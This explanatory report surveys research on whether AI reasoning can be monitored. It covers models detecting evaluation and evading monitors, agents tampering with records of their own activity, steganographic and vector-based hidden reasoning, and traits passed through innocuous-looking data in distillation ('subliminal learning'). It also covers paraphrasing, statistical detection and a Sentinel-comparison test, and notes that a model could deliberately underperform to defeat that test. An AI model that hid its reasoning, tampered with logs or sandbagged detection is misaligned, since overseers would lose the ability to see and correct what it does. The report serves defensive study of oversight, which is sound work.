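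Models appear to react to being watched. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a program was monitoring them. The reasoning a model writes under obvious observation may therefore differ from what it writes elsewhere.

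Some of the evidence is more reassuring. OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety report published with the model, says the findings on evading monitors come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained transparent when they did, and the evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered that reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

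### Reasoning disguised as other text

A model could also disguise its written reasoning as reasoning about something else, which researchers call steganographic reasoning. If models could do this well, a reviewer could read all 30,000 words, understand each sentence and still not know what problem the model had been working on.

The evidence so far suggests that hidden reasoning is difficult for models. A 2026 study of 39 models found that it gave them no advantage over writing meaningless filler text. Schulz and colleagues found that models easily learn to hide messages but have much more difficulty hiding reasoning, though they managed it on one especially favourable task. OpenAI reports no evidence of hidden reasoning in Astra's chain of thought.

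It makes sense that reasoning in disguise is harder than hiding a message. A model hiding a message only has to write something it already knows, while a model reasoning in disguise has to keep reading its concealed notes and using them for the next step as it writes sensibly about another subject.

According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed such reasoning in a production model. They offer three possible explanations: current training does little to encourage it, models have too little control over their reasoning text, or the skill is hard to learn even under pressure. Their results support the last explanation but do not rule out the other two. The success on the favourable task also shows that the difficulty can sometimes be overcome.

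Unwritten reasoning is the larger practical problem for now, because Astra already does a substantial amount of it. The system card suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need relatively little reasoning. That limit will matter less if models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down.

### Vectors instead of words

A transformer represents its work on each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Only the token it writes passes from the last layer back to the first, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000).

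A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a single token. If a model could pass the whole vector back to its first layer, it would not have to put its intermediate results into words.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a version of GPT-2 trained to feed its final vector directly into the next step in place of a token. It answered 34 percent of grade-school maths problems correctly, compared with 43 percent for the same model with written reasoning. On a logic task that required searching through many possible paths, it scored 97 percent, compared with 78 percent for written reasoning. A vector can keep several paths open at once, whereas a word usually commits the model to one.

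A vector conveys less information than its raw size suggests, for much the same reasons that a picture conveys less than its file size suggests. The last digits of each number usually have little effect on what the network does next, and many of the numbers are partly predictable from the others. If only a quarter of the 4,096 numbers varied independently, and the network responded to just four levels of each, the vector would convey 1,024 × 2 = 2,048 bits.

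In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues searched for a single vector from which a language model could reproduce a given passage word for word. They succeeded with passages of up to 1,568 tokens, or roughly 3,100 to 5,500 bits at 2 to 3.5 bits per token. They tailored the search to each passage, so a model reasoning normally may use much less of this capacity.

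| What the model passes on | Size |
|---|---|
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000, if all were equally likely | 17 bits |
| One token, allowing for how predictable text is | 0.4 to 3.5 bits |
| One vector of 4,096 numbers, as stored | 65,536 bits |
| The longest passages recovered from one vector, allowing for predictability | about 3,100 to 5,500 bits |

Even the lower estimates for the vector are about a thousand times the entropy of a typical token. But entropy is an awkward measure here, because the network calculates each vector from what came before, whereas a program draws each token at random. Anyone with the network and the same input could calculate the vector again, so in that sense nothing about it is random. It is still useful to the next layer, which would otherwise have to repeat the calculation.

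A human reviewer gets almost no usable information from unexplained numbers, whether they contain 2,000 bits or 65,536. Replacing a 40,000-token reasoning text with 40,000 vectors of 65,536 bits each would produce 2.6 billion bits of data and leave the reviewer with no text to read. Researchers might learn to translate some of the data, but they would then have to check that the translation was faithful.

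A less drastic design, called a looped transformer or recurrent depth, keeps the written text but passes vectors through some of the same layers several times before the model writes each token. If a stack of 60 layers runs four times, it can perform up to 240 dependent steps instead of 60. In the treasure hunt, the model could follow four times as many clues before it had to write down its position.

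In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Astra still produces a chain of thought, so this would not mean that it reasons entirely in vectors. OpenAI said it was confident that architectural changes had not caused the decline in how much Astra's reasoning text reveals. OpenAI's study in November found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Both claims can be true because the study covered architectures more generally, but outsiders cannot check the claim about Astra without knowing how it works.

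The dispute involves some of the people who first warned about the problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that in September he warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers now calls for them to report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office.

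Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that outside evaluators verify how much step-by-step computation each company's most capable models can do without readable intermediate text, a quantity Redwood calls "opaque serial depth". The evaluators might not see the models' designs, but they could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public one from six months earlier, including research prototypes that a company uses only internally.

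## Training data: number lists that pass on a model's preferences

Developers often make smaller or cheaper models by distillation, which means training one model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of another, the *teacher*. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers that have no apparent connection to owls. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

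### The favourite-animal test

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. It runs as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a model that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. They give the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue the list with up to ten more, each between 0 and 999. They do this 30,000 times.
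3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction about the animal, and then ask it in many different ways to name its favourite.

The lists look unremarkable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) includes one from a teacher model that prefers owls. Given 817, 53, 29, 751 and 372, the model repeated those five numbers and added 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857.

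Training on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so the researchers also train a control student on lists from a model that was not given the instruction. Only a difference between the two students is evidence that the preference passed through the numbers.

In the original study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, students named owls over 60 percent of the time, against about 12 percent in the comparison group, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Later studies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, also found large effects. They include Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, whose best result for wolves with Qwen's standard instructions appears here:

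| Study | Preference | Comparison | After training on the teacher's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Owls | about 12% | over 60% |
| Nief and colleagues | Wolves | 8.9%, before training | 50.4% |
| van der Weijden and colleagues | Donald Trump, among politicians | about 0.06%, control student | about 78% |

The effect is inconsistent. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Ministral students barely changed in any test. Training also impaired the Qwen students in the animal test, where the share of replies that simply named an animal, as requested, fell from about 99 to about 50 percent.

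### Code, worked solutions and a skill

Cloud and colleagues found the same kind of transfer when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through maths problems step by step. Teachers passed on misalignment, a tendency to give harmful answers, as well as favourite animals.

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested both formats again with Qwen, using maths solutions for animal preferences and Python code for colour preferences. In both cases, students became more likely to give answers related to the teacher's preference. They measured the relative increase in an answer's probability, so an answer can show a large increase and still be rare.

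Nature Asia, the publisher's press site, reports that Cloud and colleagues considered favourite animals and trees simplistic traits and wanted tests of more complex ones. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a test of one skill, counting the letters in words. Researchers trained a teacher model to do this, and it reached 97.6 percent accuracy. They then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student built on the same model improved at counting letters after training on those answers, though it stayed far below the teacher. A control student remained at 26.6 percent.

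### Searching the lists for the preference

A dataset of 10,000 lists contains up to 100,000 new numbers. If each number takes as long to read as a word, an average reader would need about seven hours to read them all, and would probably not detect the model's preference for owls. Hadley and Gultepe call the patterns invisible to human inspection but report no test with people. No published study seems to give a detection rate for human readers, so the evidence for the claim is that the lists look ordinary and that automated checks have failed to find the patterns.

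According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the data, and none could identify the preference. They also put hundreds or thousands of the lists in a model's prompt, without training the model on them, and it still could not name the animal. A model of the same kind does acquire the preference when it trains on such lists.

van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-lover's lists from control lists. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that if it received one list of each kind, it would rank the panda-lover's list higher 53 percent of the time.

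The classifier's slight edge is close to useless for a single list, but the two sources must differ, because otherwise the students would not. If that edge is real and the lists are independent, averaging the classifier's scores over 1,000 lists would separate the sources by about three standard deviations. A reviewer would then know that the source was unusual in some way, but not that it involved pandas. This method also needs control lists from the same model, which someone who downloads a finished dataset may not have.

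### Why the starting point matters

In the original study, the effect was strongest when the teacher and student began as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the two start with identical parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the teacher's parameters then change slightly. One small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's or, at worst, neither towards nor away from them, even if the outputs are unrelated to what changed the teacher.

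A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this works. Both start at 0. The model's answer to a number question is a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls is a. Researchers make a teacher by raising a to 1, which also changes the answer from 0 to 1. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and is trained to give the teacher's answer, 1. Both parameters affect the answer equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls without having trained on anything about owls. If the student were built differently, so that its answer was b + c, the same training would leave a at 0.

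For a larger model, let Δ be the list of changes that made the teacher, and let J be a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, shows that when training minimises the squared difference, the student's first step points in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

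Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student trains on.

As Madl notes, the theorem does not give the size of the effect. It also covers only one training step, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher and student started from the same parameters. The teacher learned the digits, while the student trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on pictures of random noise.

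Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55 percent of digits, compared with 10 percent for guessing. About 78 percent of its training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that slight component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the three extra outputs just as well. A small but persistent push was therefore enough to teach this small network to recognise digits. Language models could behave differently because they have far more parameters.

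### Information without a message

The owl preference affects the number lists as a side effect of the teacher model's internal state, and it becomes visible only in the behaviour of a suitable student model trained on them. This differs from an encrypted answer, in which a sender chooses the payload and a recipient can decode it. The teacher does not write 582 to mean "owl", and no key turns the list back into a word.

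The effect also appears when teachers get their preference by methods that don't require asking them to express it. Cloud and colleagues saw it with teachers that had acquired their preference through training, and Hadley and Gultepe saw it with teachers whose internal numbers they had altered directly. These results matter because the usual instruction to the teacher ends with a request to "imbue your answers with your love for the animal", which a sceptic could call a request to send a message.

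Bits per token is a poor measure of this kind of information. Choosing one animal from 55 takes log₂ 55, or about 5.8 bits. A hundred thousand random numbers between 0 and 999 have an entropy of nearly a million bits. Spread over those numbers, the choice of animal would amount to only about 0.00006 bits per number, yet training on such numbers can raise a student's preference for the animal from 12 to 60 percent.

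Data that can carry more information does not produce a stronger effect either. When van der Weijden and colleagues used shorter numbers with Qwen and animal preferences, the transfer generally became stronger, even though a single digit offers at most 3.3 bits of choice and a number up to 999 offers about 10. They had expected the transfer to weaken, and they suggest that using fewer distinct tokens concentrates the signal.

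How much of the teacher's preference a student picks up also depends on the form of the training data. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, compared students trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote with students trained on the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The students trained on probabilities recovered the teacher's preference almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while those trained only on the numbers fell well short even with tens of thousands.

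Suppose the preference raises the chance of one number from 10 to 10.2 percent. Someone who can see the model's probabilities notices this immediately, but with only the numbers it takes about 90,000 draws for the difference to reach two standard errors. Most of the data therefore serves to average out random variation. Chen and colleagues trained only a single vector inside each student, so the few hundred lists they used may not be enough for ordinary training.

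The effect of the same examples can also depend on the rest of the training set. In Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues' *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), a model trained only on examples of cheating on graded tasks gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, about as often as a model without that training. When the examples made up a fifth of a larger, otherwise clean dataset, the rate rose to 16 percent under one instruction. The amount of information in the examples is therefore not enough to predict both results.

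### Competing explanations

An early proposal was that some number tokens and animal tokens are entangled, so that making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later showed that preferences still transfer without the entangled tokens. They traced much of the transfer to a small share of positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

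*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal numbers, and that the student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher as it wrote its lists, almost none of the preference reached the student. Preferences also failed to transfer for four animals whose vectors could not change the model's stated favourite.

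Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only in students whose teachers had received such a vector directly. Students of instructed teachers acquired the preference without a matching vector. The two teams used different models and constructed their vectors differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained vectors directly on the instructed teachers' lists, and those vectors did not pass on the preference, which is harder to reconcile with a single-vector explanation.

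They attribute the signal to meaningless quirks in the network that teacher and student share. When they added the same random noise to the parameters of both, the effect grew 1.9-fold in one model and 1.3-fold in another. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, shifted models' favourite animals using uniformly random numbers and no teacher. The numbers that mattered differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model, as expected if the effect depends on such quirks.

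Zhao and Zhong's results fit this less easily. A teacher model that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than the probability of "emerald". In 508 of 900 tests, another answer from the same group gained more than the teacher's preferred one. If the links were pure noise, there would be little reason for related colours to rise together. The numbers can still be meaningless to a reader, because similar preferences may change the same network in similar ways.

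Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect a fragile product of LoRA, a training method that takes less computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences when they did this. Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the standing instructions given with each question. The Qwen student named wolves 50.4 percent of the time when given the instructions used in its training, but only 12.9 percent of the time without them.

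But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect does not require LoRA, and the digit network did not use it. Results differ even for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and different training settings, so a negative result such as Ministral's may be due to the settings as much as the model.

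### From one model to another

Researchers also disagree about whether the student has to be the same model as the teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, a student built on a different model from its teacher counted letters with 9.5 percent accuracy, against 9.3 percent for its control. Direct training raised the student's accuracy to 80.9 percent, so it was able to learn the skill.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a small effect across models. Researchers trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen students named cats in 57 to 80 percent of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama students did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* concludes that the effect doesn't require teacher and student to share starting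 parameters, earlier training data, size or design. A shared starting point may therefore make the effect much stronger without being necessary.

Madl suggests that how a trait passes between models depends on the trait. Different models tend to arrange related words in similar ways in their output layers, so a preference for a particular name can pass between models whether or not they share starting parameters. In one test, Madl excluded a company's name from the student's training data. The student's probability of producing the excluded name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting level, because related words carried the preference.

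Preferences seem to pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin passed between model families through normal-looking text, though only under some conditions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that selected pairs of better and worse answers had effects across models. It also describes a program that searches for an instruction that would explain such data, and the instructions it found reflected the hidden trait in plain words.

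## What re-encoding and automated detection can recover

A person reading a teacher model's number lists would probably never discover its preference for owls, but a program has described similar hidden traits in plain words. Software can also rewrite an output so that little of a hidden payload survives, compare the output with clean samples, or measure whether one model extracts more information from it than another. These tools help little when there is too much content to read, because a paraphrase of a long text takes about as long to read as the original.

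### Rewriting the output

Re-encoding an output means making a new version that keeps what people need and changes the rest, for example by saving a picture as a JPEG or having another model paraphrase a text.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They had GPT-4 and other models of the time hide a message in their answers to questions, using several methods, including two text watermarks. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answers, and they tried to recover the message with a decoder that had access to the hiding method. They chose a weaker model to paraphrase because a model that could decode the message might reproduce it in the paraphrase.

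Some methods hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, nearly all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt summarise this as at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text (about a thousand characters). Reaching that figure requires a paraphraser that sees the question and keeps only what helps to answer it, and a separate check that penalises answers that look odd.

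Some later methods build in redundancy so that the message survives edits. The two that Qi and colleagues compared carry about 14 and 84 bits per thousand tokens. The higher figure falls to 33 if the model may choose only among its likelier words. At six characters per word, the rates work out as follows:

| | Answer of 1,000 tokens | Reasoning text of 30,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy limit for chat models answering questions | 360–1,120 bits | 14,000–45,000 bits |
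| Methods built to survive edits | 14–84 bits | 550–3,360 bits |
| Methods tested in 2023, after paraphrasing | up to about 14 bits | up to about 540 bits |

The bottom two rows measure different things. The figures for edit-resistant payloads count what the sender embeds, and those payloads survive only limited editing. When Qi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, their system still recovered messages with over 80 percent accuracy, while methods without such protection recovered almost nothing. If that accuracy applies to individual bits and the errors are independent, each bit sent delivers at most 0.28 bits of message at 80 percent accuracy.

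A paraphraser can change far more than a tenth of the words. Qi and colleagues assume a censor who can't change that many, because an email provider that rewrote its customers' messages would lose customers. A company that paraphrases its own model's reasoning doesn't run that risk, so it can rewrite as heavily as the meaning allows.

The limit of 2 bits per answer is also an average, so a much longer message can occasionally get through in full. Roger and Greenblatt count a message as received only if every bit is right. Under their formula, a 30-bit message that arrives intact 8 percent of the time, and completely scrambled otherwise, counts as 2 bits per answer. Thirty bits are enough to identify one option among a billion. Over a dozen answers, the chance that at least one message arrives intact is 63 percent.

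### How much a few bits can do

Roger and Greenblatt conclude that 3 bits per kilobyte would make hidden reasoning mostly useless. That seems right for long calculations, which need many intermediate results, but another of their experiments suggests that short calculations may need very little hidden information. They trained GPT-3.5 to work out a user's politics from indirect clues and then give opinions the user would share. Its opinions matched the user's 54 percent of the time when it answered directly, and 80 percent of the time when it could first record one intermediate result in innocuous wording.

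The intermediate result was one of 18 election years, or about 4.2 bits. At 3 bits per kilobyte, it would fit into about 1,400 characters, which is shorter than many chat answers. The model did not find this method itself, and in two of six training runs it did not learn to use the method accurately.

The figure of 3 bits is also only the most that the tested methods got through, and another method might do better. Researchers wrote those methods as programs, with more computing steps and more time for experiments than a model has while writing an answer, so models of that period might have managed less. But a much more capable model could find regularities in language that the researchers did not think of. The results are from 2023, and both models are now long out of date.

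### What paraphrasing costs

When GPT-3.5 paraphrased GPT-4's answers to maths problems, the paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers. On a broader set of requests, an AI judge preferred the answers 8 percent less often after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing added about 5 percent to the cost of running GPT-4, at October 2023 prices, and 50 percent to the waiting time. Roger and Greenblatt expect it to reduce quality more where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

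Some choices are hard to paraphrase no matter how much effort goes into it. If an answer contains a large prime number for use in encryption, the paraphraser may be unable to generate another, even if the choice of number looks suspicious. In code, the order of two function calls could carry a bit, and swapping them is safe only if the program behaves the same either way. A weaker model may not be able to tell whether it does. This problem grows as the gap widens between the model that writes the output and the strongest model that people trust to rewrite it.

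Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing against hidden information of different kinds. They trained a model to summarise loan applications so that each summary secretly carried one bit, the applicant's nationality, which determined the right decision in this artificial dataset. They built six versions. Two hid the bit in formatting, two in wording and two in the meaning, such as how favourably the summary presented the facts. Without paraphrasing, the trained recipient made the right decision every time. The table gives its accuracy after a gentle paraphrase and after one that changed as much as possible:

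| Where the bit was | Gentle paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the gentle paraphrase fully removed only one of the six. The aggressive paraphrase's 38 percent is well below guessing, which suggests that it often reversed the signal instead of erasing it. A recipient who noticed could reverse the answers and be right 62 percent of the time.

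Neither paraphrase corrupted many of the bits hidden in the summaries' meaning, and a better paraphraser would not help, because it would preserve the meaning that carries them. If a summary presents an applicant's degree as a drawback, a faithful paraphrase must too.

These results are compatible with the limit of 3 bits per kilobyte because one bit per summary is below it. Even a rate too low for a long hidden calculation can carry enough information to determine whether a loan is approved.

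The aggressive paraphrase also damaged the content. An AI judge found that it had lost or changed relevant information in 16 percent of summaries, and in 24 percent for one of the six versions, compared with about 3 percent for the gentle paraphrase. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". Vaguer wording also tended to obscure unfavorable details. A model that judged ordinary summaries, with no hidden bit, rejected 67 percent of the applications it should have rejected, but 59 percent after the aggressive paraphrase.

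### Paraphrasing as a test for hidden reasoning

Developers can also use paraphrasing to look for a code. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The company had another model paraphrase Opus 4.6's reasoning texts, then trained one copy of an earlier version of Opus 4.6 on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording held useful hidden steps, the copy trained on the paraphrases should do worse.

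Either result is ambiguous. If the copies do equally well, there may have been no code, the copies may have had too few examples to learn it, or it may have survived the paraphrase. In the loan experiment, five of the six versions wholly or largely survived the gentle paraphrase. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or merely damaged the reasoning.

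Anwar and colleagues propose a rival test, so they have an interest in finding fault with paraphrasing. They also planted their codes deliberately, and a code that a model developed on its own during training might be less tidy and easier to disrupt. Maths reasoning probably leaves less room for choices of emphasis than a loan summary does. Their experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail on real reasoning texts.

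A reviewer can't tell from a paraphrase whether the original concealed anything, or what it concealed. Paraphrasing could also remove evidence. If the reasoning includes a passing remark that the model skipped a check, a paraphraser instructed to keep only what helps answer the question may drop the remark. Developers who paraphrase reasoning before a model continues from it should therefore keep the original for reviewers.

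### Comparing an output with clean samples

Statistical detectors look for signs of a payload without changing the output. Researchers usually build one by training a program to tell apart thousands of samples with and without payloads. This works well when the payload disturbs something the program can count, such as the last digits of a photograph's pixel values or the word frequencies in a carelessly watermarked text. It can't work when the payload leaves the probability of every possible output unchanged, as provably undetectable methods aim to do.

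A detector also needs clean samples from the same version of the model and the same kind of request. Suppose a model uses "however" in 2 percent of its sentences. A set of 5,000 clean sentences will contain about 100 uses, give or take 10. If a payload raises the rate to 3 percent, the count will be about 150, far outside the normal range. But a routine update to the model could also raise the rate to 3 percent, and so could a week in which users asked more legal questions. Without matching samples, the detector can't tell these changes from a payload.

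For a chat answer, the company that runs the model can often produce such samples. If it suspects someone has tampered with the program that selects the words, it can run the same model on the same requests with an untampered program and compare the results.

Reasoning text has no agreed reference set of this kind. New samples from the same model would contain any code it had learned, and samples from an earlier version would differ in many harmless ways.

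Many developers rely on another model to flag reasoning text that looks suspicious. Anwar and colleagues point out that this approach also depends on a standard of normal text, though an informal one.

Research on detecting hidden information in text also lags behind research on hiding it. Yan and colleagues count 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, only five of which they list as suited to large language models. Researchers usually test detectors on film reviews, tweets and news stories, so the published error rates may be a poor guide to performance on a chat model's answers or a long reasoning text.

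Even a good detector produces many false alarms when payloads are rare. Suppose 100 outputs in a million carry a payload, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of clean outputs. It would flag 90 real payloads and about 10,000 clean outputs, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At 15 minutes per flag, checking them would take about 2,500 hours, or almost eight months for a team that spends 75 hours a week on them. A detector is more useful for comparing large groups of outputs, such as all the answers from one version of a model, because small deviations add up across a group and the team has far fewer alarms to investigate.

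### When nobody manages to read the message

Reviewers could also try to decode a suspicious text, or ask a model to try, but failure is weak evidence that the text contains no hidden message. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, told three small commercial models to hide short messages in 7,200 ordinary answers. The model that wrote each answer then tried to recover the message from it. In 168 cases the model failed, but a checking program that knew the message could reconstruct it from the text.

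The checking program also found messages in 706 answers in forms the instructions had not described. The researchers had added some of its search methods after looking at the answers, which could have led them to see patterns that arose by chance. But the same methods found nothing in 1,500 texts that the researchers paired with unrelated messages. The program could still miss messages in forms nobody had thought to look for.

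Recovery depended heavily on which model read the texts. Given the same 158 texts and instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts, which may have helped it. In another set of 72 texts, more detailed instructions raised Claude's score from 5 to 57, so the low scores were not entirely due to a lack of ability. A company that used only one of these models as its monitor could reach very different conclusions depending on which it chose.

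Recovery rates can also overstate how many bits the text itself delivered. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden message changed by one letter. Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in four. It may have replaced an unlikely string of letters with a likely word, as people do when they overlook a typo.

### Comparing two recipients

Anwar and colleagues compare how much a text helps two readers. One is the recipient, who may know a code, and the other, which they call the Sentinel, has similar abilities but does not know the code. This comparison doesn't require decoding the text or knowing what normal text looks like.

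They define the usable information in a text as the improvement it brings to a reader's best possible score on a chosen task:

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text),

where U is the highest average score the reader could achieve. The *steganographic gap* is the recipient's improvement minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = I(recipient) − I(Sentinel).

Suppose a reviewer suspects that a model's notes on a set of yes-or-no questions contain hidden answers. The reviewer has the model answer the questions with and without the notes, then has a Sentinel do the same.

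| | Correct without the notes | Correct with the notes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Dividing it by the recipient's 40-point improvement gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three-quarters of the benefit went only to the reader who may know a code.

Subtracting the scores obtained without the notes keeps a difference in general ability from being mistaken for a code. If the notes raised the recipient's score from 70 to 85 percent and the Sentinel's from 50 to 65, both would gain 15 points and the gap would be zero, even though the recipient scored higher with and without the notes.

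Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. If the reviewer in the example used 100 questions for each of the four scores, the gap would have a standard error of about 9 points. A 30-point gap would be easy to detect, but a 2-point gap would take about 8,300 questions per score to reach two standard errors.

The gap doesn't measure how many bits are hidden. One hidden bit that gives the answer to a yes-or-no question can raise a score from 50 to 100 percent, while a thousand hidden bits about something else would leave it unchanged. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because reviewers care most about hidden information that affects what a model does.

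### What the gap detected

The gap generally behaved as intended in experiments with planted codes. In one experiment, the recipient got a model's reasoning in plain text, while the Sentinel got a version with some words in a simple cipher. As the share of words in cipher rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to use code words while keeping track of a series of coin flips. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel knew none of the code words, 0.29 when it knew some, and close to zero when the recipient and the Sentinel were the same model. Giving the Sentinel more time to think narrowed the gap and helped it work out the code more often.

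They then used the gap to train a paraphraser, rewarding it for making the text as useful to the Sentinel as to the recipient and penalising it for changing the recipient's answer. This almost eliminated the gap, mainly because the paraphraser made the hidden content readable instead of destroying it. The result was for a small code on a simple task.

The gap also appeared in all six versions of the loan experiment, where the recipient was right 27 to 52 percentage points more often than the Sentinel. These included the two versions that hid the bit in meaning, where it survived both paraphrases. Part of the largest gap came from unfamiliar formatting that lowered the Sentinel's accuracy. When the Sentinel first rewrote those summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 percent, which would reduce the gap from 52 to 35 points.

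A separate loan experiment shows why a zero gap doesn't make a text harmless. A model learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Any reader could pick up the tone, so the Sentinel and the recipient both predicted about 88 percent of the decisions, and there was no positive gap. The summaries were still biased, and a human reviewer might miss the bias because each summary could look reasonable on its own.

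### Where the comparison can fail

The reviewer has to measure the gap on the right task. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in maths reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve the problem, but it grew sharply with the amount of cipher when the task was to find remarks the researchers had inserted about being in a test. A reviewer who checked only the maths would have missed those remarks. In the loan experiments, by contrast, the researchers knew from the start which decision the hidden bit would affect.

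The method also needs questions with known answers, a text the reviewer can give to both readers, and a safe place to observe what they do with it. Reasoning texts usually meet these conditions. But if a hidden instruction takes effect only next month, a test today will show no benefit to the recipient.

A poor Sentinel can create a gap even when there is no code. The text may be too difficult for it, or the reviewer may have given it bad instructions. Trying Sentinels of different abilities helps, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. A weak Sentinel can also produce a negative gap if the notes help it more than they help the recipient.

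A recipient that recognises the test could deliberately do worse and make the gap disappear. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because the recipient would have to match the score of a Sentinel it can't see, and ignoring the text altogether would look suspicious. But recent models often suspect they are being tested, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model that is trying to defeat it.

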